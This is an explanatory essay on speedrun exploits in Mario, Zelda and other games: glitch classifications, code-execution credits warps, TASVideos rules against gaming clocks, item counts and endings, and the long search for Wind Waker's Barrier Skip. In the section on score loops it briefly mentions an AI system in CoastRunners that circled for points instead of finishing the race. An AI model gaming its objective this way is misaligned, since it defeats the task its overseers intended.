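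The researchers label 14 glitches "correct but surprising behavior" because the code does what it should but the result is odd. In some levels of *Super Mario Bros. 3*, the screen scrolls by itself, and Mario loses a life if he runs too far ahead. If he enters a pipe too early, he can die after going in. The rule seems to work as written, but nobody would expect it to apply inside a pipe. The researchers at first also classified this glitch as bad handling of an exceptional situation, but later dropped that label.

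These cases are closer to unintended uses than to malfunctions. Unintended uses may make up more than 6% of exploits, because the wiki lists glitches, and a player who thinks of a trick as normal play would not add it. Neither the deathwarp in *Ocarina of Time* nor the spike jump in *Celeste*, a platform game from the 2010s, has an obvious place on such a list. In the spike jump, the player dashes up through a row of deadly spikes from below without dying, touches the floor the spikes stand on and jumps off again. Cook and colleagues describe it as a basic technique for runners of the game.

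### Numbers that do not fit

Super Mario games store numbers in fixed amounts of memory, and some glitches come from copying a number into a space that is too small. *Super Mario 64* uses two bytes to count the coins Mario collects in a level, but only one byte to save the player's best total. One byte can only hold values from 0 to 255, so the game saves the remainder after dividing the total by 256. A player who finishes with 999 coins gets a record of 231, and a player with 256 coins gets a record of 0.

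The same mistake in the code for Mario's position has much stranger effects. Each of his coordinates is a 32-bit floating-point number, which can be enormous. To find the floor below him or the ceiling above him, the game first converts the coordinates to 16-bit integers, which run only from −32,768 to 32,767. Ukikipedia's *Parallel Universe* gives the example of a coordinate of 40,000. That is too large for 16 bits, so the number wraps around:

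40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536

The game then checks for a floor at −25,536. If the level has one there, Mario can stand on an invisible floor at 40,000, far outside the level. The same happens at 105,536 and at every further step of 65,536, because all these positions have the same 16-bit value. Players call the resulting copies of the level parallel universes.

According to Ukikipedia, the game shortens coordinates only when it checks for floors and ceilings, though Forward and colleagues write that it does so for collision checks in general. Checks for walls and objects use the full coordinates, so a parallel universe has the level's floors but none of its walls, enemies or coins, unless the player brings an object along. A player can get around a wall by leaving the real level, walking to the spot in a copy that matches the other side of the wall, and coming back.

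To reach a copy of the level, Mario normally has to move about 262,144 units in one frame. The game divides each frame of movement into four steps and cancels the movement if a step would put him where there is no floor. Each step therefore has to land in a copy, and the copies are 65,536 units apart. Forward and colleagues say a runner would need 12 hours to build up this speed using other glitches. On the original console, the game may also crash before Mario gets that fast. To work out how far he should lean as he walks, the game multiplies his speed by 16,384 and converts the result to an integer. The conversion fails above about 2.1 billion, which Mario reaches at a speed of about 131,000, half of what he needs.

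This makes parallel universes mainly a tool for TAS makers and for people who try to finish the game with as few jumps as possible. There is also a vertical version, called the overflow jump. If Mario drops far enough below the level, his shortened height matches a floor in the real level. The game then compares that floor with his full height and, because he is below it, lifts him onto it. According to TASVideos, the makers of one tool-assisted run discovered this move while testing another trick.

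Live runners have gained far more from a missing speed limit. If the player makes Mario long jump forwards, then pulls back on the stick and keeps jumping against a staircase or steep slope, he starts to move backwards. The game does not limit his backward speed, so it grows with every jump. The game checks for collisions only at the end of each of the four steps in a frame, so if Mario is moving fast enough, he can be in front of a thin wall at one check and behind it at the next.

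Runners use this backwards long jump on the castle's endless staircase, which keeps returning Mario to a lower step until he has 70 stars. The jump makes him fast enough to get past the point that would send him back. Nintendo later fixed this by limiting his backward speed. If the original code checked only for speeds above a maximum, it would have missed backward speeds, which are negative. Forward and colleagues assigned two *Super Mario 64* glitches to a weakness of that kind, and the backwards long jump may be one of them. If so, one of the most valuable exploits in the game belongs to a group that makes up only 5% of its glitches.

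Players are still finding flaws in how the game handles numbers. In 2024 Sjmhrp, who makes tool-assisted speedruns, discovered that rounding errors can move a rolling log out of its place on a mountain, though nobody has found a use for this. GamesRadar+ reported that repeating a 34-frame loop 2.8 million times, over 36 days, makes the log drift through a cliff.

### Guessing causes from the outside

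The classification's main weakness is that Forward and colleagues inferred the causes from what happens on the screen. They knew other people had reverse-engineered the games' code but chose to rely on their own knowledge of software engineering. They admit they could not always tell whether a glitch was intended behaviour.

Their worked example is the wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.*, in which Mario's foot catches on a wall and he can jump again in mid-air. They reasoned that the game lets Mario move slightly into the wall and then corrects his position. Before the correction, it detects a block under his feet and allows a jump. They classified this flaw as doing things in the wrong order.

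This guess is well supported. According to TASVideos, the game does check for a floor while it is still pushing Mario out of the wall. *Super Mario Bros. 1 bugs and mechanics explained*, which a programmer known as -7 based on the game's code, adds that Mario has to be moving slightly faster than one pixel per frame to get two pixels into the wall and onto the corner of the block below.

Other causes would be almost impossible to guess. When Mario hits a block from below, the game runs a routine on any enemy standing on it. Part of this routine turns flying turtles into walking ones, and it selects the enemies to change by their ID numbers, which are 9, 13, 14, 15 and 16. -7 found that the game runs the routine twice, presumably by mistake, and that the second time it compares those numbers with the enemy's horizontal position on the screen. Almost any enemy 14 or 16 pixels from the left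 edge therefore becomes a green turtle, and one at 9, 13 or 15 pixels becomes a red turtle. Super Mario Wiki describes a green shell that turns red if the player hits the bricks under it at the right time, which is probably the same bug.

The least reliable code is "improper check or handling of exceptional conditions", which covers 29 glitches. The researchers used it when the game got into a state its programmers had apparently not planned for and something strange happened, so it describes the player's experience better than the cause. They say some of these glitches probably belong in other groups.

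### From 1985 to 1996

Input validation errors fell from 50% of the glitches in *Super Mario Bros.* to 5% in *Super Mario 64*, while time-and-state errors rose from 28% to 54%. Forward and colleagues suggest that input validation errors fell because Nintendo's programmers gained experience and moved from assembly language, in which they wrote out each processor instruction, to C, a higher-level language whose tools catch more simple mistakes. The games also grew from about 8,000 lines of assembly in *Super Mario Bros.* to over 600,000 lines in the reconstructed code of *Super Mario 64*, which gave programmers much more state to get wrong.

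This is a reasonable guess, but four games are too few to test it. The fall in input errors is the clearer of the two trends. Their share dropped with every game, and their number fell from 16 to 6 even though the list for *Super Mario 64* is more than three times as long.

The rise in time-and-state errors could partly come from the coding method. One researcher did the first round of coding for the three 2D games, and another did it for *Super Mario 64*. A third merged their work and all three agreed on the final codes, but they don't report how often two people would independently have chosen the same code. All 17 early checks are in *Super Mario 64*, the game the second researcher coded. Without them, time-and-state errors would make up 39% of its glitches, about the same as in *Super Mario Bros. 3* and *Super Mario World*.

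The claim that *Super Mario World* was written in C is probably wrong too. It came out in 1990 for the Super Nintendo, and Retro Reversing's *Super Nintendo (Super Famicom)* estimates that at least 90% of commercial games for that console were written in assembly. The only C game it names is unlicensed. Nintendo's later *Super Mario Kart*, for the same console, was also written in assembly, judging by the leaked files in Retro Reversing's *Original Super Mario Kart Source Code (Gigaleak)*. If *Super Mario World* was as well, the share of input errors fell from 50% to 14% before C could have made any difference. Experience could still explain the fall, since Toshihiko Nakago programmed all three flat games.

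### Beyond Mario

The Mario study covers only four games from one company, but an earlier study covered 155. For that 2007 paper, Wilma and William Bainbridge collected 751 glitches and assigned a cause to 580 of them (77%), using ten codes in three groups. They collected only about five glitches per game, compared with 59 in the Mario study, and their causes are less specific, with one category called "bad code".

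Forward and colleagues compared the two schemes and found that some categories match. The Bainbridges' "model discrepancy" resembles the badly drawn boundary, and their "bizarre maneuver", in which a player does something very unusual, largely overlaps with unplanned situations and correct but surprising behaviour. So neither type is unique to Mario. The comparison cannot show whether the percentages would be similar in other games, because the two studies classify glitches differently.

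The researchers also suggest why games have so many glitches of the second type. When something unexpected happens in other software, the program can refuse the action or stop with an error message. A game that did this would ruin the player's progress, so programmers try to keep it running. This is better than a crash for most players, but it also means that a runner who gets the game into a state nobody planned for can often keep playing.

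## How do players game the finish line, the clock and the completion count?

Many exploits save time within a game, for example by getting Mario through a wall. Others target the measures of success, which are the finish line, the clock and, in some categories, a count of items or points. The best evidence on these comes from TASVideos, because its judges must decide whether each tool-assisted run really finished the game. They publish their rules and argue about them on the site's forum.

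### Leaving out more of the game

A skip removes part of a game, but the runner usually still has to play from there to the end. *Beating Illusion of Gaia in 17 Minutes* describes a very large skip in a Super Nintendo adventure game. In this TAS, the player never leaves the first town on foot. Instead, the player corrupts the save data to duplicate a collectable item, the Red Jewel, until there are 50. These open a warp to the last boss, which the player still has to beat. The run takes 16:27 from the start of the journey to the last hit on the boss, when the human record was 1:18:09.

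Some wrong warps skip far more than the hidden vine in World 4-2 of *Super Mario Bros.* *Submission #10765* (Challenger, 2026) explains one in the Super Nintendo version of *Prince of Persia*, which has 20 levels. When the player quits from the pause menu, the game runs for one more frame. If the player quits on the last frame before the prince enters a new room, the game uses the extra frame to draw the half-loaded room. It looks up some loose rubble at out-of-date memory addresses and draws a cloud of garbage instead. If the prince is touching the cloud during that frame, the game writes a value to the wrong part of its memory. In the right spot, this changes the current level number, which lets the run skip 15 levels in its first minute.

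In *Ocarina of Time*, a wrong warp called Ganondoor takes Link from the first dungeon to the last. Runners still had to fight Ganon at the end. In 2012, Zfg became the first runner to set a record with it, finishing in 34:59, almost 12 minutes faster than the previous record. By mid-April the record was under 25 minutes, so accounts of that year differ on how much time the exploit saved.

Arbitrary code execution let runners skip the fight as well. In *Ocarina of Time*, they make the game treat the name of a save file as instructions, and the right names start the credits. Runners had finished in under 13 minutes this way by January 2020, and the record of 3:51 also relies on code execution. The any% record for *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City* has also fallen, from about 53 minutes to about 12.

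The shortest times come from tool-assisted runs. A forum thread on TASVideos lists a run of *Super Mario Bros. 3* by Masterjun and ais523 that takes 0.78 seconds. The site times a run from when the console is turned on to the last button press needed to finish the game. In this run, that press comes about 47 frames after the console is turned on, long before Mario could have entered a level.

### The Super Mario World credits warp

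Players can reach the credits of *Super Mario World* without beating the villain, Bowser. The game plays them once its memory holds 24 for the game's mode and 8 for the cutscene, which normally happens after the last battle. Masterjun, who makes tool-assisted runs, found a way to set both numbers from inside an early level, about 100 seconds after the console is switched on. Another player's earlier run did something similar but relied on a bug in the emulator. Masterjun's run works on a real console, and his notes on TASVideos explain how.

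He first uses a glitch with Yoshi, the dinosaur that Mario rides, to turn a flying block into an object with the ID number 250. The game never uses an object with that number, but it still looks up the address of the object's code. The address it gets is in the part of memory that lists what to draw on the screen, and the console then runs this list as if it were a program.

Each entry in the list has four bytes. The first two are the horizontal and vertical position of a picture, the third is the picture's number, and the fourth holds other properties. A player can hardly affect the last two, but can set the positions by moving things around. Masterjun wanted the list to contain an instruction to jump to the controller data, where the console stores which buttons are pressed. In decimal, the bytes of that instruction are 76, 24 and 66. A P-switch, a large button that Mario can carry, uses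 picture 66. If the switch is at horizontal position 76 and vertical position 24, the first three bytes of its entry form the jump instruction.

Masterjun spends most of the run getting the switch to the right place in the list. The game gives each new object the highest free slot, so he has to fill the higher slots by creating five Yoshis, which don't disappear when they leave the screen. Later he needs a mushroom, but it would appear next to the wrong Yoshi, so he has to get rid of four of the Yoshis.

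After the jump, the console runs the button presses as code. Masterjun uses four controllers that supply two bytes each, so he can enter eight bytes at a time. The program that sets the two numbers needs 11 bytes. He therefore spreads it over the last four frames of input, with an instruction that makes the processor wait for the next set of button presses.

*Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* gives a shorter account of SethBling's live credits warp. He moves objects until their positions form a pointer (a memory address), and a flaw in how the game loads objects makes the game jump there. In this account the pointer leads straight to the credits, whereas Masterjun's leads to the controllers, where he enters instructions that start the credits.

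People once thought the trick was nearly impossible by hand. SethBling first did it on a real console in about six minutes and cut his time to 4:49 a day later, according to The A.V. Club's *A speedrunner tricked Super Mario World into ending in 6 minutes*. Kotaku reported that he reached 54 seconds with a newer variation. *Pernicious Kingdoms* gives 45 seconds for one of his runs and lists another runner's 41-second record from June 2020.

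The best tool-assisted time had reached 41.68 seconds a year earlier. That figure includes the time after switching on the console, which live runs usually leave out, so it isn't directly comparable with live times. *Submission #6432* (Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun, 2019) describes a different way to make the game run the players' own code. Yoshi eats a Charging Chuck, an enemy that is normally immune to his tongue. The game has no proper code for this, so it jumps to an address where the console has no memory. The processor then reads whatever value last passed along its wiring and runs it as an instruction. Through a chain of coincidences that depends on where Mario and Yoshi are standing, the processor eventually reaches the controller data. The program the players enter there takes only three frames, because it calls the game's own routine for starting the credits.

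TASVideos' *NEW CREDITS WARP WITHOUT ACE FOUND BY AMARATICANDO* describes another version, which uses no code execution and instead writes a new value directly to the game's mode. Like the others, it skips every obstacle between the first level and Bowser and changes only what the game checks before it plays the credits, so making the levels harder would not have prevented any of these runs.

Once players can run their own code, it is hard to say what a record measures. They could make the game jump to any level, and each choice would give a different time. TASVideos therefore allows code execution in its main class only for any% runs, and requires players to use it "to its fullest extent". Its rules from before November 2021 made the reason clearer by forbidding players to use code to skip "smaller and arbitrary portions of the game" than they could have skipped. So judges must at least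 have foreseen players choosing how much to skip to create a new record.

In January 2014 Masterjun showed how far this control goes by reusing the first 100 seconds of his credits run and then programming the simple games *Pong* and *Snake* inside *Super Mario World*. A long argument followed about whether he should also have played *Snake* as well as possible (TASVideos, 2014). feos, who judged the run, pointed out that a fast run of *Snake* would need an ending, which would be "whatever Masterjun programs". feos accepted the run as a demonstration that others could replace by programming something better.

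### Time that the clock leaves out

The *Pokémon Yellow* run with 0:00 on the clock and the turtle race that Mario wins in zero seconds both exploit a timer inside the game. Such a timer may also stop during menus, pauses or cutscenes, so a runner who cares only about that timer can spend as long in them as he likes. TASVideos accepts runs that aim for in-game time into its main class only if this makes the play itself faster than aiming for real time would. Its older rules excluded runs in which aiming for in-game time "makes actual gameplay longer". This suggests that judges had seen runners waste real time to save in-game time, or expected them to, though the rules include no example.

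The one example in the current rules is *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where a bonus meant to reward speed penalises it if runs are timed in real time. The game awards bonus points for finishing a level quickly, then counts them up on the screen, and a bigger bonus takes longer to count. According to TASVideos, a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) that aimed for the lowest real time would therefore include long waits to keep the count short. The makers of *Sonic* runs use in-game time to avoid this.

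So neither kind of clock is reliable for every game. Under the rule that TASVideos settled on, the choice of clock depends on which one leads to faster play, and a judge has to watch the play to determine that.

Challenger's *Prince of Persia* run, submitted on 1 October 2026, aims to minimize in-game time, though TASVideos lists it at 7:15.383, the time from switching on the console to the last input. The in-game clock is part of the story, since the prince has two hours to save the princess. To warp, the player quits through the pause menu and restarts from the title screen, which takes real time but presumably doesn't use up any of the prince's two hours. The prince also dies on purpose on Level 17, partly to stop the game from getting stuck at the start of Level 20. Using the menus is a less clear case of gaming the clock than standing still would be, because the warp requires them anyway.

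The site's own timing also leaves a loophole, because the clock stops at the last necessary input rather than at the ending. A TAS maker can stop pressing buttons as early as possible and let the game run to the end without input, however long that takes. The current rules expressly allow this, so a run can have a better time than another and still reach the credits later. The older rules did prohibit taking this further by setting the emulator to keep pressing a button automatically after the input file ended.

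Runners can also save time by playing a different version of the game. Hemmingsen notes that runners of role-playing games often play in Japanese or Chinese, even if they can't read the language, because the text is shorter and takes less time to appear. TASVideos allows this but subtracts the time it saves. In an example from its older rules, a new run on a Japanese cartridge is 101 frames faster than the published run on an American one. If the Japanese title screen is 100 frames shorter, the judges count an improvement of one frame.

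### Items that nobody collected

In a 100% run, the game usually tracks progress with a counter or an inventory, and players have found ways to fill these without completing the tasks they are meant to record.

In *Ocarina of Time*, players can duplicate some items and write others straight into the inventory by corrupting memory. The game's community has a separate version of 100% that allows both. In a TASVideos forum thread, a player asked whether the site would accept such a run as full completion. Nach, a site administrator, asked whether the original items could still be collected afterwards. They could, and a player who duplicated heart pieces until Link had 20 hearts and then picked up the real ones would get extra hearts all over the screen. Nach concluded that this was not full completion, because the player had put items in a menu without collecting them.

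Another member, Niamek, replied that heart pieces are all the same, so a player who picks up a copy has still collected a heart piece. Niamek also pointed out that the ordinary 100% run leaves out dungeon maps, compasses and some upgrades. This is a reasonable complaint about the list, but it doesn't show that copying one heart piece is the same as finding all of them. The moderator Mothrayas eventually answered that the site would not count copied or memory-written items towards full completion.

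TASVideos now bans changing completion statistics "through heavy glitching or memory/save corruption" and counts only events in actual play. Its older rules require players to increase a progress counter by the means intended for it, and to collect each item in a set separately rather than the same one several times.

That last clause was based on a real case. In a game about collecting guitar picks, a forum member found that Mario-style wall clipping could restart a finished section. If the player had first collected ten picks there, the game counted them towards the next guitar and put the used picks back. This seemed to save about 3,000 frames compared with collecting the picks normally.

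Nach's account suggests that most of these clauses came from actual submissions. When the staff expanded the rules on completion, he wrote that the new wording mostly recorded how judges were already handling such cases. The exception was the section on games that never end, which covered some situations that nobody had submitted yet.

*Submission #5910* (luckytyphlosion, 2018) catches all 151 Pokémon in *Pokémon Blue* in 37:55 by corrupting memory. According to the notes, it does not use arbitrary code execution or change the game's record of which Pokémon the player has caught, so the maker evidently saw a difference between making Pokémon easy to catch and faking that record.

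A bug can also help a player collect items legitimately. In *Metroid: Zero Mission*, beating a certain boss makes the game add a piece of armour to the player's inventory and remove it from its usual place. This counts under the older rules, even if it is a programming oversight, because it happens through ordinary play. A site administrator points out in TASVideos' *Rule clarifications regarding game completion* that the ban on corrupting memory applies only to full-completion runs, not to any% runs, which only have to reach the ending.

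Scores are easier to inflate than item counts because many games let players earn the same points repeatedly. The current rules allow runs that aim for the maximum score but ban "infinite scoring loops that delay completion". The older rules describe such a loop as repeating a technique until the counter reaches its limit, or until it overflows and drops to zero or below. Their examples, which players evidently already knew, are going backwards through warps, collecting extra lives and then dying, and a glitch that stops the clock in the boxing game *Punch-Out!!*. Without the ban, the best strategy in such a game would be to put off finishing it, much as an AI system playing the boat race *CoastRunners* circled for points instead of finishing.

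If a game can't be finished without such a loop, the older rules exclude it from score runs. They also forbid playing past the ending to earn more points. Until July 2022, TASVideos allowed maximum-score runs only for games with no better definition of full completion. It then opened the category to all games.

### Reaching the end or playing through

An any% run only has to reach the game's ending, but players disagree about what counts as one. In *How to define a game's ending?*, gia starts with a normal playthrough of *Pokémon* and removes one part at a time. Most people accept a run that skips the maps, and probably one that skips the final boss. The player could then skip the last cutscene and never save the game, leaving only the credits. Next, the credits could be too garbled to read, then lose their music, then repeat forever. Or the game could show nothing but still unlock everything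 a player gets for winning. gia could not find the point where the run stops counting as a completion.

Several people replied that viewers must be able to see that the game is over. One player expected people to reject a run that ended with the hero standing in his house, even if the game's memory recorded a victory. Others preferred to decide each game separately. An earlier run of *Super Mario Bros.*, which ended in a glitched level called −3, had caused a long argument because nothing on the screen showed that Mario had won.

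Judges at TASVideos instead compare how the game behaves after the glitched ending with how it behaves after a normal one. If some essential part of the ending has not run, they don't count the game as complete. Members discussed several borderline runs in a TASVideos forum thread.

| Run | Length | Verdict | Reason or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pokémon Yellow*, "save glitch" | 1:10.47 | Rejected | The player could not return to the title screen, and the game had not saved the victory |
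| *Mega Man* | 0:32.11 | Accepted | The game acted as if complete, although it had not marked every stage as beaten |
| *Kirby's Avalanche* | About one frame | Rejected | It went straight to the credits and showed no play |
| *Aladdin*, "demo glitch" | 0:02.64 | Rejected | Judged too trivial or too close to what a person could do without tools |

The *Pokémon* run shows why the judges don't rely on what appears on the screen. It displayed "THE END", but a player who can write to the game's memory can display those words without finishing the game. Patashu, a forum member, argued that the credits of *Kirby's Avalanche* don't prove anything either, because players can watch them however much of the game they have beaten. Under the older rules, an ending screen also proves nothing if the game shows the same one for success and failure.

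The behaviour test is harder to game than one based on a picture, but people can still disagree about how to apply it. MESHUGGAH, another member, compared the *Pokémon* and *Mega Man* verdicts and asked which parts of an ending are essential. feos answered that this could be "absolutely anything", and that a glitched ending sometimes can't match a normal one perfectly.

The test is hard to apply to *Contra III*. A glitched run skips the final boss and the credits and shows only the final score. When the player presses Start, the game returns to its introduction, as it does after a normal victory, and it doesn't save anything, so there is little later behaviour to compare. On TASVideos, feos said that judges settle such doubts by checking whether the game's basic ending routines ran.

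Some people still object because they think a speedrun should involve playing the game. In the thread that Nach started, one contributor argued that reaching the end as fast as possible follows the letter of "game completion", but that its spirit is to play the game through as fast as possible. He wanted pure speed categories to ban tricks that corrupt the game and skip large parts of it. Earlier in the thread, a member who never enjoyed runs with code execution had complained that they break the spirit of the game. Another had replied that many things in a TAS do that, and that a run can be a real speed record whether or not anyone enjoys it.

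If a run must include some play, it is hard to decide how much is enough. Warp, a member who agreed with rejecting the *Kirby's Avalanche* run, asked whether it would have been acceptable if the first level had appeared for half a second before the credits. He offered no threshold and conceded that judges and the community would have to decide somewhat subjectively. Whether a run reached the ending routine is easier to judge, because the code provides evidence. The usual compromise is a separate category for people who want to see more of the game.

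TASVideos refuses some quick routes to the end, including ones the designers provided. A player may not use a level select or enter a password to jump ahead, although he may reprogram the game through its controllers. According to the older rules, a password defeats the purpose of showing how quickly a superhuman player could beat the game. Mothrayas gave the more technical reason that entering a password starts a new game from a chosen position, so nothing the player did before it matters. He made an exception for *Deadly Towers* because the game fills in the password after the player dies, and the player only has to confirm it.

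Games without an ending need an artificial finish line, and players would choose the nearest one. The TASVideos rules let a run stop once the game breaks down and prevents further progress, or once the player has completed the first full loop, seen all the content or beaten the hardest loop. To discourage early stops, a run that goes further replaces one that stops sooner, even if it takes longer. feos once wrote on TASVideos that reaching the maximum score did not count as finishing such a game, but it does under the current rules.

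Since 31 December 2022, the site's judges also no longer reject a run for being trivial. They would now need another reason, such as the lack of a real ending, to reject a two-second run like the one of *Aladdin*.

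## Which exploits could have been foreseen?

To prevent an exploit, a designer could try to predict what kind of flaw it will use, where in the game the flaw will be, and how much of the game it will let players skip. These are separate predictions. A programmer in 1985 could know that numbers overflow without knowing which number in *Super Mario Bros.* would overflow, or whether anyone would gain from it.

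### The kind of flaw

The best figures come from *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms*. Of its 237 glitches, 58 fit no entry in the public catalogue of programming mistakes, and the paper introduces seven new codes for them.

| New code | Glitches |
|---|---|
| Bad boundary definition | 20 |
| Correct but surprising behaviour | 14 |
| Entity limit (more objects than the game has room for) | 9 |
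| State exit too early | 5 |
| Incorrectly shared behaviour | 5 |
| Improper correction of illegal state | 3 |
| Failure to recheck a condition | 2 |
| Total | 58 |

These 58 glitches are 24% of the total. The other 179, or 76%, are of kinds that programmers already recognise in ordinary software. But 29 of the 179 have the catch-all code for badly handled exceptional conditions, which is too vague to help programmers much in foreseeing a glitch. Without those 29, the count falls to 150 of 237, or 63%.

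This is an upper bound on what Nintendo's programmers could have predicted. MITRE compiled the catalogue in the 2000s, and the last of the four games came out in 1996. The researchers also knew what each glitch did before they looked for a matching mistake, and it is much easier to label a known failure than to think of it in advance. They point out that entity limits resemble two catalogue entries about software running out of resources. Counting those nine glitches as familiar would raise the figure slightly, to 67%, which is also an upper bound for the same two reasons.

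### Old flaws in new games

By 2019, when Nintendo released *Super Mario Maker 2*, players had been documenting Mario glitches for decades. The game lets people build levels in the style of the older Mario games but doesn't share their code, so it can't simply have inherited their bugs. The Mario researchers took a quick look at its glitches and found that players could still pass through surfaces and that slopes still caused glitches.

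Super Mario Wiki's *List of Super Mario Maker 2 glitches* includes some that closely resemble the originals. In the *Super Mario Bros.* style, Mario is not supposed to jump off walls, but he can if he is big, comes out of a door in mid-air next to a wall, and crouches. In the *Super Mario World* style, Bowser moves faster than normal when he is between two gentle slopes.

The game also freezes if it has to handle more than 1,024 objects. A cap of 100 normally keeps players far below this limit, but the cap does not apply to coins with wings. The programmers probably foresaw this kind of flaw and missed one place where it could occur.

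These comparisons rely on what the glitches look like, and similar-looking glitches can have different causes. Still, Nintendo must have expected in 2019 that players would try to get through walls. Super Mario Wiki's *List of Super Mario Bros. Wonder glitches* describes a way through a wall in a later game by bouncing off a bumper. Even a specific, published bug can return. Twinfinite reported that a crash involving Yoshi in the first *Super Mario Maker* seemed to be back in the second.

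Programmers sometimes remove a flaw they know about. In *Doom*, a player who ran forwards and sideways at once could cross a square diagonally in the time it took to run along one side, according to Speed Demos Archive's *Zigzagging Through A Strange Universe*, which makes diagonal running about 41% faster than running straight. John Cash of id Software, *Doom*'s developer, told Speed Demos Archive that his team wrote the movement code correctly for *Quake*, so the trick was never possible there. This flaw was probably easier to avoid than most because it came from a general rule about movement, not from a particular wall or door.

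### The search for Barrier Skip

Runners of *The Wind Waker*, a Zelda game from 2002, spent years looking for an exploit before anyone could perform it. Partway through the story, Link takes the Master Sword from a castle under the sea. A magical barrier blocks the bridge from the castle to Ganon's Tower, the last dungeon. The player is supposed to complete two more dungeons and collect the pieces of the Triforce, a sacred relic, before returning to break it.

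Anyone who knew the story could see how much time skipping the barrier would save. On the TASVideos forum, TAS maker MUGG asked whether it would be "the best skip ever". ZeldaSpeedRuns' *History* dates the first progress to June 2010, when a runner got behind the barrier's first invisible wall.

ZeldaSpeedRuns' *The Hyrule Barrier* explains why the early ideas failed. The barrier consists of a region that knocks Link back and, slightly behind its edge, a solid wall with no top. Runners learned to cancel the knockback by taking out Link's conducting baton on the frame when he stopped blinking after a hit, but any further damage restored it.

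This ruled out the most promising way over the wall, the zombie hover, in which Link has no health left and the player keeps him in the air by rapidly pressing a button. Link has to take damage to start hovering, and he would die before he stopped blinking. He could also drop below the barrier, but he would have nothing to land on. KlydeStorm, who had found many of the game's other skips, wrote on the forum that with the techniques available, "I don't think it's going to happen".

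The first successes came in *The Wind Waker HD*, a 2013 remake. In August 2016 the runner Girtana1 posted a video of Link on the far side, but people had seen so many fakes that he took it down. Another runner, LinkOscuro, then got through using item sliding, a glitch found only in the remake that lets Link build up enormous speed. By then the search had lasted about five years and there was a bounty of at least $800, according to Kotaku's *Wind Waker Speedrunner Finds Glitch People Thought Was Impossible*. Runners could not repeat the skip reliably until early 2017, when Girtana1 did it again while software recorded his controller inputs, as described in Kotaku's *One Glitch Just Completely Changed Wind Waker HD Speedrunning*.

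The first estimate of the skip's value was far too low. The skip seemed to require an item that takes a while to get, so in 2016 Kotaku expected it to save about five minutes for the time being, not the hour that some runners had imagined. By April 2017 the remake's record had fallen from 3:38:24 to 1:35:57 (Raine, 2017, *After Nearly 15 Years, Barrier Skipping is Possible in The Wind Waker*). Some of that drop came from new routes that runners built around the skip.

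None of this helped in the original game, where Link couldn't go fast enough. In May 2016 a runner called dragonbane0 had suggested stopping the game from loading the barrier instead. On 27 June 2019 a player found a glitch that leaves an arrow stuck in Link's hand, and five days later another runner used it to produce unlimited arrows. On 5 July dragonbane0 used these arrows to perform Barrier Skip. The player fires arrows inside the castle until they fill the game's memory, then walks outside. The arrows are still taking up memory, so the barrier doesn't load, as Zelda Dungeon's *wind waker barrier skip finally discovered* explains. The record for the original game had stood at 3:48:17 for a year. By 28 July, after runners had found quicker ways to fill the memory, it was 1:15:20.

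Players then found that Link could go straight through the barrier after all. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Bomb Push Clipping* explains that the game checks for walls in two steps. It first treats Link as a single point and stops him if a wall lies between his old and new positions. Then it checks a circle around him with a radius of 35 units and pushes him back if the circle touches a wall. Neither check stops Link if he moves at least 35 units in one frame through a tiny gap where two walls meet.

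Rounding errors leave such a gap in the barrier. In February 2020 a runner called bowserisbored got Link through it by dropping a bomb, which pushes him more than 52 units in a frame. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Hyrule* gives the required position to several decimal places, and Link must face in one of 16 directions out of a possible 65,536. In October 2024 the TAS maker TrogWW found that a running slash with the sword also moves Link just far enough. Anyone who bought the game in 2002 could do a running slash, although placing Link precisely enough is much harder.

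MUGG was amazed by the sword method and wrote on TASVideos of having "quickly dismissed" the idea of getting through a one-pixel gap during early testing. Another member had assumed after 2019 that nobody would ever find a direct way through. So the people who knew the game best foresaw that a way past the barrier would be valuable, but were wrong about where to look and whether one was possible. Nintendo presumably expected players to try to get past, since it is hard to see why else the barrier would have both a knockback region and a wall of unlimited height.

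Barrier Skip is well known because the search for it succeeded. Archives rarely record failed searches, so this case doesn't show that runners' hunches are usually right.

### Useful combinations of harmless glitches

In 2002, a tester who saw an arrow stuck in Link's hand would probably have reported it as a minor visual fault. The fault became important only because the game had limited memory and the barrier was an object that needed some of that memory. To foresee the effect, the tester would have had to connect all three facts.

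The zombie hover took even longer to become useful. A player mentioned it in a forum post in August 2007, but nobody took any notice. In June 2010 another player rediscovered it by jumping out of Link's boat into lava and rapidly pressing the button. The next day KlydeStorm used it to skip a dungeon key and a boss. Within five days, a runner with a controller that presses buttons automatically had used it to skip one of the last fights in the game. Unlike with Barrier Skip, where players knew what they wanted but lacked a method, they had this method for almost three years before they saw how to use it.

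An exploit can also make other exploits more valuable. In *Twilight Princess*, another Zelda game, runners can get the Master Sword before finishing any dungeons, which lets Link warp between places and change in and out of his wolf form at will. According to gymnast86, in *Submission #5857*, this makes many of the game's other early shortcuts useful. A designer who looked only at the shortcut to the sword would underestimate how much time that shortcut saves.

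### What the developers knew

A patch is weak evidence that a developer foresaw an exploit, because it shows only what the developer knew when writing the patch. By then, players have often published the trick. Scully-Blaker (2018), in *The Speedrunning museum of accidents*, sorts developers' responses into prevention (removing the exploits), compromise (leaving some in) and endorsement (designing a game for speedrunners). He considers prevention the most common, based on his own observations rather than a count. Most prevention happens after players have found the exploit.

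Shigeru Miyamoto, the producer of *Super Mario Bros.*, has given some evidence of what his team foresaw before release. Game Informer (2010) quotes an interview in which he says that unlimited fireballs gave Mario too much of an advantage, so the team restricted them. In Pure Nintendo's *Miyamoto talks about the original Super Mario Bros*, he says the team deliberately let players earn extra lives over and over with a trick and tested how hard it should be, but players turned out to be much better at it than expected.

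Players could also collect more lives than the game could handle. The Mario researchers list a glitch in which losing a life with 128 lives causes an immediate game over, presumably because the game reads such a large number as negative. The designers had foreseen the trick, and even where players would do it, but not how many lives they would collect. In a later remake for the Super Famicom, the Japanese version of the Super Nintendo, the developers kept the trick but limited it to about 128 lives.

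Nintendo's *Too Difficult Even for a Developer* describes that remake. Satoru Iwata, then the company's president, recalled that many of the original game's tricks involved moving around "in ways we never intended". The developers tested the remake themselves because Nintendo had no dedicated debugging staff at the time. They left in harmless glitches and fixed the ones that might interfere with progress. Some people felt that the remake handled slightly differently, and one developer thought the fixes were probably the reason.

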